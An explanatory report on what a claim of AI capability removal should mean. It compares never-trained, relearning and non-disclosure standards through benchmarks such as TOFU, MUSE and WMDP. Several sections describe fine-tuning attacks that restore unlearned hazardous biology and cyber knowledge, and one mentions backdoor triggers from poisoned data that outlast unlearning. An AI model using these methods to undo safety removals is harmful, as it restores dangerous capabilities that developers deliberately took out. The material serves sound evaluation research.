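# What Standard Should a Claim of AI Capability Removal Meet?

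## What does a claim of capability removal say?

A removal claim is a developer's statement that a named capability, body of knowledge or set of data is no longer in an AI model. Developers have legal and security reasons to make one. European privacy law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and publishers have sued over the use of their articles in training. Some knowledge helps attackers as much as defenders, and a developer may prefer to release a model without it. The Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

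Researchers disagree about what would make a claim of capability removal true. A model can pass one reasonable test and fail another, so a regulator or customer who is told only that a capability was "removed" cannot tell which test the developer had in mind.

### Training, weights and systems

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights. The developer feeds the network a large amount of text, called the training data. When the network predicts the next piece of text badly, an algorithm changes the weights to improve the prediction a little. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning comes later and costs much less. Someone trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes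 the weights again. This can give the model a new skill or restore one that the developer tried to remove.

The product people use includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Many systems also store documents for the model to consult and records of past conversations. A customer's address can remain in those stores after the developer has changed the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore hold, in their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that evidence about a model alone does not establish removal from the deployed system.

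How a developer releases a model determines what outsiders can do with it. Users of a closed-weight model reach it through the developer's servers, where the developer's filters are in place. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights, run them and train them further. The developer cannot recall those weights, and the filters on its servers do not cover downloaded copies.

### Why a model is unlike a database

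An engineer can delete a customer from a database by erasing the customer's row, but nobody can identify which of a model's weights hold one person's address. Each training document changes a great many weights slightly, and other documents change the same weights. Deleting the document from the training data afterwards leaves the weights unchanged.

A second difficulty is that a model may be able to infer information that no training document states. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between technical experts and data protection regulators, gives an example. One sentence in the training data places Lucy at John's house on Saturday, and another places John's house in Washington. A model trained on both may be able to tell a user that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a search for "Lucy" and "Washington" together would find nothing to delete.

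Because of these difficulties, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by specialists in machine learning, law and policy, distinguishes between removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model's weights, and suppression, which keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. Its examples show that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the information that the filter keeps from users. The extended version of the paper gives the reverse example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, apparently because the licensed pictures include people's holiday snaps from Disney World.

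A method's name does not establish whether it removes a capability or suppresses it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts published techniques by what their inventors intended, then reviews findings that many techniques meant for removal may in practice work as suppression. The distinction is best applied to a technique's results, which requires testing.

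### What developers do to a model

Some vocabulary is useful here. The forget set is the exact training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The main interventions are these:

- Retraining: the developer discards the old model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set.
- Data filtering: the developer takes the unwanted material out of the training data before training the model on it.
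- Post-hoc unlearning: the developer alters the weights of a finished model, for instance by running the usual training procedure in reverse on the forget set so that the model gets worse at predicting it.
- Refusal training: the developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain questions or to answer that it does not know.
- Output filters: separate software checks each answer and blocks the unwanted ones before they reach the user, while the weights stay the same.

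Retraining gives the strongest assurance about the data, but it is the most expensive option, often too expensive for a large model. According to Gray and Smith, the experts at the July 2025 meeting agreed that retraining on request and post-hoc unlearning were still mainly research topics, and that most developers relied on filters to suppress unwanted output. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their training data.

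Writers use the phrase "machine unlearning" for many of the items on this list, but not always the same ones. Strictly, it means changing a trained model to remove the influence of some data. More loosely, it means changing the model to remove some knowledge or behaviour. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for keeping the phrase for the strict sense. It also advises readers not to rely on the label, but to ask what the developer guarantees and what the developer measured it against. That advice is sound whether or not one accepts the proposal.

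### Three standards

The never-trained standard requires the model to be indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a reference model, which is roughly what the same training would have produced without the forget set. The standard covers any influence of the forget set on the model's behaviour.

Under the relearning standard, restoring the capability by further training must take at least a stated amount of data, training steps or money, called the recovery budget. A developer who adopts this standard makes a promise about what other people could do to the model later.

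The non-disclosure standard, the most familiar of the three, requires that the model or system not reveal the material or perform the task when someone asks under stated conditions. A model or system can meet this standard even if the material or the ability to perform the task remains in the weights.

### An example: the confidential manual

Suppose a firm that makes espresso machines learns that a developer has trained a chatbot on the firm's confidential service manual. The firm writes a quiz of 100 short questions about the manual, such as how tight a certain bolt should be or what a certain fault code means. The chatbot answers 90 correctly. After the firm complains, the developer applies post-hoc unlearning, sees the score drop to 21, and announces that it has removed the manual.

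The firm asks for more evidence. The developer trains a reference model on the same data except the manual, and this model answers 20 questions correctly. It can answer some questions because the answers are common knowledge in the trade, such as the nine bars of pressure at which most espresso pumps work. Testers then fine-tune each model on the manual and count the training steps it needs to reach 90 correct answers. For comparison, they also test a version of the original model that the developer had only trained to refuse questions about the firm's machines. All the figures are invented.

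| Model | Correct answers out of 100 | Training steps to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 0 |
| After post-hoc unlearning | 21 | 200 |
| After refusal training only | 0 | 50 |
| Reference model | 20 | 2,000 |

If the two sides had agreed on a non-disclosure standard that lets the chatbot answer at most 25 of the questions, the unlearned model would pass. It would fail a relearning standard that requires at least 1,000 steps, because 200 steps are enough to undo the unlearning.

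The result under the never-trained standard depends on the test. The unlearned model's quiz score is one point away from the reference model's, so it passes if the tolerance is three points. But it regains the old score ten times as fast as the reference model reaches it, which is hard to explain unless much of the manual is still in the weights. Yoon and colleagues recommend including recovery tests for this reason, and the model fails when one is included.

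The refusing model has the lowest score in the table, so it would rank first if a lower score meant better removal. It easily passes the non-disclosure standard, but it scores 20 points below the reference model because it won't even give the pump pressure, which a model trained without the manual can supply from other sources. If the firm had set the limit at five correct answers instead of 25, the reference model itself would have failed the non-disclosure standard, even though its training data never included the manual.

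Real experiments have found a gap similar to the one in the last column. Shilov and colleagues trained small language models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned the models on biology text until each predicted it as well as a baseline model did. A model that underwent post-hoc unlearning needed 13 million tokens (fragments of words), while models trained on filtered data needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. The filtered models are the closest in the experiment to a reference model, so post-hoc unlearning had apparently left a good deal of biology knowledge in the model.

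The gap is sometimes reversed. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar comparison for models that generate images. Every unlearned model recovered the forgotten material more readily than a retrained model did when the material was pictures of celebrities, but recovered less of it when the material was handwritten digits. A model that recovers less might do very well under a relearning standard, but it still differs from a model that was never trained on the digits, which would relearn more of them.

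### What a complete claim has to specify

"We removed the manual" leaves five things open.

One is the target, since the developer may mean the text of the manual, the facts in it, or the skill of repairing the firm's machines. If the manual also made the model better at diagnosing espresso machines in general, that improvement is a derived capability, meaning a general skill that was gained partly from the forget set and reaches beyond the examples in it. A quiz on the manual's contents would not detect it. Targets defined by topic are even harder to specify. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets Stephen King should forget his life, his novels, quotations from them, or talk about the film adaptations. Somebody has to choose, because the training data doesn't determine what the target includes.

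A claim of removal should also state what the model was compared with. A fall from 90 to 21 compares the model with its original version. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that this comparison measures only how much the model has changed. To learn whether the changed model resembles one never trained on the data, testers have to compare it with models retrained without that data.

The meaning of a removal claim also depends on the level of access tested. A test through the public chatbot covers the model, its filters and anything else the developer has added, while a test on the weights covers only the model. For an open-weight model, the test on the weights is the one that matters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters. An output filter may be fully effective in the chatbot but has no effect when someone runs the weights directly.

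The budget is the amount of effort the removal must withstand, along with how that effort is measured. "At least 1,000 steps" means little unless the developer also specifies the training text, because training on the manual itself is a different test from training for the same number of steps on public repair guides.

The last element is the tolerance, the difference that both sides will accept. It should be greater than zero because training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same data come out somewhat different. A second reference model might score 18 or 22 on the firm's quiz instead of 20, so it would make no sense to require exactly 20. Xu and colleagues add that testers should fix their thresholds before they judge the results, and that a missing test leaves a claim unsupported. They also want the claim to state how long the removal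 must last, because a later update can bring the material back.

Settling these points would have let the developer in the example make a claim more useful to the firm. It could have written that the model, when used through the public chatbot, answers 21 of the firm's 100 questions, compared with 20 for a model trained without the manual. It could have added that anyone who obtained the weights and the manual could restore the old score in about 200 steps.

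## Must the model match one that was never trained on the material?

The never-trained standard comes from research on deleting individual people's records. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers, who may withdraw at any time, and it emails researchers when some of them do. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints one of these emails, sent after researchers had already trained thousands of models on the data. The paper proposes that a model should end up as if the withdrawn record had never been in its training data. Much later work on language models adopted the same goal.

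### From subtracting records to retraining parts of a model

The computer scientists Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes their method, in which the learning algorithm uses a small number of sums computed from the training data instead of the data itself. To delete a record, the developer subtracts its contribution from each sum and updates the model. This suits a simple spam filter that counts how often each word appears in spam. Once the developer subtracts a deleted email's words from the counts, the filter is identical to one trained without that email.

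Each step in training a neural network starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so a document seen early affects every later step. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out that the method of sums is reliable only when the algorithm fixes in advance what it will compute from the data, and that no efficient way of training deep networks meets this condition.

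Researchers therefore looked for ways to retrain with less computation. Ginart and colleagues worked on k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into groups and represents each group by the average of its members. One of their two methods rounds every average to the nearest point on a grid. Deleting one record among thousands barely moves the average, so the rounded value usually stays the same. The algorithm checks for a change and retrains only if it finds one. Across six datasets, the two methods handled deletions more than 100 times as fast, on average, as the usual algorithm.

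Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA approach applies to neural networks too. The developer divides the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before that record entered training. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

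SISA offers the same assurance as full retraining, but according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the proof covers only deletion requests that aren't made in reaction to the published models. It doesn't cover someone who asks for deletion because a model has just revealed their address. The larger obstacle for language models is probably the loss of accuracy, since a model trained on a twentieth of the data may be much weaker.

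### Exact unlearning

Because of the chance involved in training, the definition of exact unlearning compares two sets of odds. Suppose D is the training data and F is the forget set. Unlearning is exact when

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same probability distribution as Train(D without F).

The left side is the model produced by training on everything and then unlearning F, and the right side is the reference model. The two procedures match if they have the same probability of producing any given model, even when individual runs produce different models.

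Retraining from scratch meets the definition automatically, so researchers often call it the gold standard. Exactness is a property of the procedure, so examining a single finished model cannot establish it. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights. Xu and colleagues stress that matching answers on a list of prompts isn't enough either.

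An algorithm can meet this definition without protecting privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an algorithm that outputs its entire dataset could support deletion. After a request, it would output the remaining records, exactly as if the deleted one had never been included, and would still reveal everyone else's data.

### Approximate unlearning and what epsilon means

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the definition with an idea from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the output of an algorithm. Take any set S of possible models. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate, pronounced "epsilon, delta", if

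P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

and if the same holds with the two models exchanged. Here e is about 2.718. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. When both are zero, unlearning is exact.

The formula is easier to interpret as a limit on an investigator. Suppose the investigator receives one model and has a test that raises an alarm when it finds leftover influence from the forget set. Let S be all the models that would set off the alarm. The chance that a reference model is in S is the false-alarm rate, and the chance that an unlearned model is in S is the detection rate. The inequality then becomes

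detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the same relation for differential privacy. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate can be at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 13.6%. The limit changes quickly with ε:

| ε (with δ = 0 and 5% false alarms) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
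| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

At ε = 0 the alarm is as likely for a reference model as for an unlearned one, so it carries no information. At ε = 3 the first inequality allows an alarm probability above 100%, so the limit of 95.3% comes from the same inequality with the models exchanged. A developer could truthfully advertise a mathematical guarantee with ε = 3 even though an investigator might detect the leftover influence almost every time. A removal claim that uses this definition must therefore state its numbers.

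The guarantee is strong when ε is small, because it covers every possible test, including tests by people who have the weights. But the proofs cover few kinds of model. Guo and colleagues worked mainly with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of each example. Their method estimates what the weights would have been without the deleted record, then relies on random noise added during training to hide the remaining error. That error can grow with each deletion. Bogen and colleagues report in a position paper that nearly all methods with such proofs were designed for models that classify or predict, and do not directly apply to models that generate text or images.

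A developer can also satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee without changing the model if differentially private training already limits every record's influence tightly enough. According to Guo and colleagues, most models trained this way lose a significant amount of accuracy.

### Close in weights or close in behaviour

An unlearned model's weights can be numerically close to the reference model's and still reveal what was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model in which each training example has its own weight, which stays at exactly zero unless that example is in the data. An unlearning method might shrink one weight from 1 to 0.001. This is very close to the reference model's zero, but anyone who sees 0.001 knows that the example was there.

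Requiring the weights to be numerically close is also too strict for large networks, since two reference models that differ only in the order of their training documents may have quite different weights. The (ε, δ) definition avoids both problems by comparing how likely the two procedures are to produce each set of weights.

Testers can also compare behaviour, such as the probabilities that two models give to different answers. Yoon and colleagues accept either kind of comparison, as long as the baseline is a model retrained without the forget set and the measure of distance is explicit. A guarantee about the distribution of weights is stronger, because it extends to anything computed from those weights, including every answer. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) states the general rule. Similar answers do not guarantee similar weights. The unlearned espresso chatbot,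 for example, nearly matched the reference model on the quiz but relearned the manual much faster.

### How TOFU and MUSE use a retrained model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that brought the never-trained standard to language models. It uses invented facts so that nothing else in the training data could teach them to the model. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned two language models on all the pairs. To serve as reference models, they also fine-tuned fresh copies with 2, 10 or 20 of the authors left out.

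TOFU's main measure is the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, testers divide the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to the right one, adjusting for length. When asked which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, a model that has learned the answer gives "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance", so its ratio is low. The testers reword the correct answer first, because fine-tuning makes the exact wording in the training data unusually probable.

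Maini and colleagues then use a standard statistical test to compare all the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality and counts a value below 0.05 as a detectable difference. None of the four methods they tried scored above 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. With more authors to forget, some models scored above 0.05, but they had become unusable and often produced gibberish.

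A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. With two authors, the test has only 40 questions, and under Maini and colleagues' formula the two cumulative distributions could be up to 30 percentage points apart at their widest and still pass. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is just under 10 points. A model that outputs gibberish can also pass, since it may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, as a reference model does. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would fail the (ε, δ) definition for any reasonably small ε and δ, and they report a separate score for general usefulness to expose it. Testing the definition directly would require many trained models. They note that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, which is not feasible with large language models.

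Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For the news test, they chose a base model released before the articles appeared, then fine-tuned one copy on all the articles and another only on the retain set. The table gives some of their results. The first two columns measure how much the model's output overlaps with the forgotten articles and with correct answers to questions about them. The last column measures overlap with correct answers to questions about the retain set, which the model should still know.

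| Model | Overlap with forgotten text | Answers about forgotten text | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |

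The retrained model scores above zero on the forgotten articles, presumably because some answers are easy to guess or overlap with other news. Plain gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse, reaches zero but leaves the model unable to answer anything.

The privacy column comes from a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Lee and colleagues measured how well the test separates forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, and compared the result with the retrained model's. A score near zero means the test works equally poorly on both models. A large negative score means the model still predicts the forgotten articles suspiciously well, and a large positive score means it predicts them suspiciously badly, which also reveals that they were once in the data. The second version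 of gradient ascent scores within about two points of the retrained model on questions about the forgotten text, but its leakage score is 108.1, a problem that the questions alone would not have revealed.

### Should "unlearning" mean only this?

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers have moved away from the comparison that makes such results meaningful. Several later studies use TOFU's questions but leave out the reference model, and count a failure to reproduce the answers as success. Even in MUSE, they note, only the privacy measure is defined by comparison with the retrained model. On the two memorisation measures, a lower score simply counts as better. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has no defined set of training data to forget. It measures whether the model answers fewer questions correctly.

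They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set, because this goal does not depend on anyone's view of what a model should say. The developer's choice of training data, forget set and training procedure determines the baseline. A target defined by topic has no such baseline.

The definition also requires removing any derived capability that the model gained from the forget set and that the reference model lacks. Developers may dislike this when the capability is useful, as with mathematical skill gained from unauthorised reasoning traces. Yoon and colleagues also apply this requirement to poisoned data, which attackers plant so that a model misbehaves when it encounters a certain trigger. A model might still respond to the trigger even if it cannot repeat the planted documents. In a study they cite, existing unlearning methods often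 failed to remove such behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues also present opposing views, one of which is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request. They reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is hard to reach, and that a developer who can't retrain should name a substitute baseline or claim something else. This is convincing as an argument about words, but it leaves the developer few ways to meet the standard. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of methods in the literature up to mid-2026 and found that none made a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. A developer who claims to have achieved this in a large language model through post-hoc unlearning would need unusually good evidence.

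Another objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong target, even if retraining took less compute. It may invent an answer because it lacks the facts, or give the correct answer because another document contains them. Yoon and colleagues consider both outcomes consistent with unlearning, which concerns the influence of particular data and does not guarantee that the model will answer truthfully or stay silent. They regard keeping the model silent about what it could learn from permitted sources as a separate policy. On this view, someone who asks for deletion may get unlearning as defined and still be unhappy with the result.

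Other critics say it is enough for the model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues agree when the only aim is to control what users see, but not when the aim is to remove the data's influence, which can survive in derived capabilities. They would also accept "unlearning" as a broad term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each comes with its own guarantee and baseline. That compromise would probably cause less confusion than trying to get people who already use the word to give it up.

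### Which model would have existed otherwise?

"A model trained without the manual" could describe several different models, and the differences between them matter most when the goal is to remove a skill. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can remove particular documents before training but cannot pick out a general idea, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, because a model may piece it together from many sources. Xu and colleagues add that a conveniently chosen forget set (the data selected for removal) may omit records that contributed to the skill.

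Suppose the espresso firm wants the chatbot to lose the skill of explaining how to repair its machines. If the forget set contains only the firm's manual, the reference model may still learn repair from other manufacturers' manuals, and the unlearned model can match it while still giving good repair advice. If the forget set also includes plumbing forums and textbooks on pressure and heat, the reference model lacks abilities unrelated to coffee. The result depends largely on which documents are chosen, so a developer who uses this standard for a skill should publish the rule for choosing them.

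Copies and paraphrases raise a similar problem. A dealer may have posted the manual online, and a mechanic may have described the same repairs in a blog. If these pages stay in the retain set, the reference model can learn from them, and by Yoon and colleagues' reasoning the unlearned model should be able to answer too. The firm would reasonably want leaked copies in the forget set. The mechanic's independent notes are harder to classify, and the mathematical definition doesn't help because it takes the forget set as given.

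The developer must also decide what to do with the training time that the deletion frees. Bourtoule and colleagues say that retraining should keep all other settings the same. But if a developer removes 50 billion tokens from a run of a trillion, the number of passes through the data and the total amount of training cannot both stay the same. The developer could train for less time, repeat some of the remaining text, or add 50 billion tokens of something else. The choice makes a negligible difference if the deleted material is one manual, but it might matter for a whole subject such as biology, particularly if the new text covers a neighbouring field. When the claim concerns the influence of the data, leaving the gap unfilled seems closest to the definition, since replacement text has its own influence. But a developer who wants to know how good a filtered product could have been has reason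 to fill the gap.

Later stages of training can also include the material. If the developer used the original model to write fine-tuning examples, some of them may contain facts from the manual. A proper reference model would need new examples.

### Can a stand-in replace full retraining?

Yoon and colleagues list alternatives for a developer who cannot retrain the whole model. If the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without it, as TOFU and MUSE do. The developer can also run the comparison on a smaller model, but a small model may memorise less than a large one, so success there may not carry over. A third option is to use a copy of the model saved just before the data entered. That copy lacks both the unwanted data and everything the model learned afterwards, so a tester may not be able to separate their effects.

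A suitable reference model is still not enough if the tester compares too little of its behaviour. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) repeated the TOFU task of forgetting 1% of its invented authors, using Llama 3.1 8B and gradient ascent. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so the best possible score is zero. The score rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, which still fails TOFU's threshold but looks like considerable progress. When they replaced the reworded answers with the original ones, the score was −31.05. The model could still recite original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

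Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. For each question, testers draw 100 answers from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference model. For each answer, they divide the probability assigned by the model that produced it by the probability assigned by the other model, and take the natural logarithm. They average the results for each set of 100 and add the two averages. If the reference model gives one of its answers a probability of 10% and the unlearned model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. Identical models score zero. To set a realistic target, Cho and colleagues measured the distance between three reference models trained with different random starting points.

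None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came near that target, and two of them moved further from it as unlearning went on. One question is about the profession of an invented author's father. The reference models give plausible answers, such as videographer or dermatologist. "A professional videographer" has a probability of about 30% in one of them and about 0.2% in another, which shows why a single reference model is a poor guide. The probability is below one in a million in all five unlearned models. Some of these models repeat a single word such as "the", and another often responds that the subject is beyond its understanding, whereas a model never trained on the author would probably give a plausible guess.

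Image generators showed the same pattern. Cho and colleagues tested methods for removing Van Gogh's style and found that one, ESD, got a perfect score from a program that checks whether pictures look like Van Gogh's. Yet unlearning increased the model's FADE distance from a model trained without the style, from 108.2 to 209.4. The distance between two such reference models was 1.92. When asked for a Van Gogh, the reference models consistently painted in a different style of their own, while the unlearned model produced pictures with no particular style. An observer would be able to tell from those pictures that someone had tried to remove a style.

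FADE has limits too. It covers only the prompts that testers choose, and a model that has collapsed into nonsense gets an enormous score, which is little evidence of what remains in its weights. Testers therefore need evidence that a measure works before they rely on it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests whether each of 12 measures can distinguish models known to have the target knowledge from models known to lack it. It also tests whether each measure remains reliable after harmless changes to the model, such as storing the weights with less precision.

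The reference models in TOFU, MUSE and Cho and colleagues' experiments took little compute to train because the forget set was added during fine-tuning. If the espresso manual had been in the pre-training data, a reference model made by repeating only the fine-tuning would also have been trained on it, and the comparison could make a failed removal look successful.

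## Must the capability stay gone under further training?

A developer without a good reference model can still promise that restoring the capability will take a certain amount of work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should ideally hold up even under small amounts of fine-tuning. The relearning standard replaces "small" with a number, the recovery budget.

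### Defining the recovery budget

Testers first choose a family of attempts, A. Each attempt is one way of training the model further, with its own data and settings. They also choose a score, s, that counts as recovery. The recovery budget of a model M is then

B(M, A, s) = the lowest cost of any attempt in A that brings M to a score of s or more.

The model meets the standard if this budget is at least the amount the developer promised. If every attempt falls short of s, the testers know only that these methods would need a larger budget than the one they tested to reach it.

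In the espresso example, the testers trained the unlearned chatbot on the manual in one way, and it reached 90 correct answers after 200 steps. Suppose they had also tried a second way that took only 80 steps. The budget would then be 80, because anyone who wants the manual back can use the faster method. Adding attempts to A can lower the budget but never raise it. Raising s can only increase the budget or leave it unchanged. A developer can therefore get a flattering figure by making few attempts or setting the threshold high.

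### The same model can have very different budgets

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, matters a great deal. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested nine earlier methods for removing knowledge or making it hard to restore. They applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on material from the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They stopped when the model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, or after 510 steps. The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

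The table shows two of the nine methods and the original model at four of the five learning rates. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. TAR simulates retraining attacks during unlearning and trains the model to withstand them. The figures are numbers of steps, averaged over three runs. Where the model did not reach 60%, the table gives its final score instead.

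| Model | Score at start | Lowest rate | 5 times as high | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have found TAR almost unaffected by 510 steps of training. At ten times that rate, TAR lasted 66 steps. None of the nine methods held up at every rate tested, and at the three highest rates all of them passed 60% within 90 steps on average.

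The result also depends on the threshold and the step limit. At the lowest rate, RMU would have passed a test that set recovery at 60% and failed one that set it at 55%. A longer run might also have taken it past 60%. The original model scored only 48.2% before any of this training, so a 60% threshold requires more than a return to the old score, and the table probably overstates how long that return would take. At the three higher rates in the table, RMU needed only 10 to 13 more steps to reach the threshold than the original model, which had never undergone unlearning.

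Fine-tuning can restore most of a removed capability even without hazardous training text. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues examined a published model whose score on the biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% under RMU, then among the strongest methods available. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised the score to 62.4%, and fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which did not overlap with the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6%. The same ten examples raised the score of a model with refusal training to only 57.0%, so RMU was slightly easier to undo than refusal in this test.

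McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found that 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text could restore the original biology scores of models unlearned with RMU or a method called ELM. A customer who fine-tunes such a model on harmless documents might undo the removal by accident, so a test that uses only the forget set is incomplete.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

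Training on the espresso manual could raise the chatbot's score by uncovering what unlearning left in the weights or by teaching the manual from scratch. The number of training steps doesn't distinguish between the two unless the testers know how long learning from scratch takes. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this criticism of earlier relearning tests and proposes a design that avoids the problem.

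They start from a definition of complete removal. A model may know that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, with the model trained and unlearned in the same way. Unlearning has fully removed the year if the final weights give no clue as to which world they came from. In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

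Deeb and Roger test whether information remains after unlearning by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearn all the facts, then split them at random into a training set T of 628 questions and a held-out set V of 157. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Since T doesn't reveal the answers to V, any that return were still in the weights. Training on T can bring them back because unlearning hid both sets in the same way, so reversing its effect on T tends to reverse it on V.

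They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T ÷ original model's accuracy on V after the same training.

The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent on the forget set combined with normal training on the retain set. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

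The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%. So 88% is far above what guessing would produce, but it doesn't mean 88% of the facts survived.

If the model failed to learn T, perhaps because its weights had become hard to train, a low score on V would be weak evidence that the capability was gone. Testers should therefore report its scores on both T and V.

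Deeb and Roger ran the same test on invented birthdays added to the model by fine-tuning. They concluded that tests with facts added this way may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training. TOFU and MUSE both add their forget sets by fine-tuning, so good results on them may not carry over to knowledge from pre-training.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used a similar design with facts about celebrities. They unlearned the facts until two small models answered none of the questions correctly, retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set, and tested them on the rest. After unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 68%. The retraining and test questions were different but not necessarily independent, so some of the rise could reflect new learning. Inside the models, units that had supported the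 right answer mostly still did so after unlearning, but other units had begun to suppress it. Further training can disrupt this suppression and restore the answer. With a new unlearning method that limits the suppression, accuracy after retraining was 15%.

Removal methods have improved further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but training on T brought it back to 54.6%. The best new combination of methods lowered the score to 25.9%, and training on T raised it only to 31.6%. The model kept almost all of its general knowledge.

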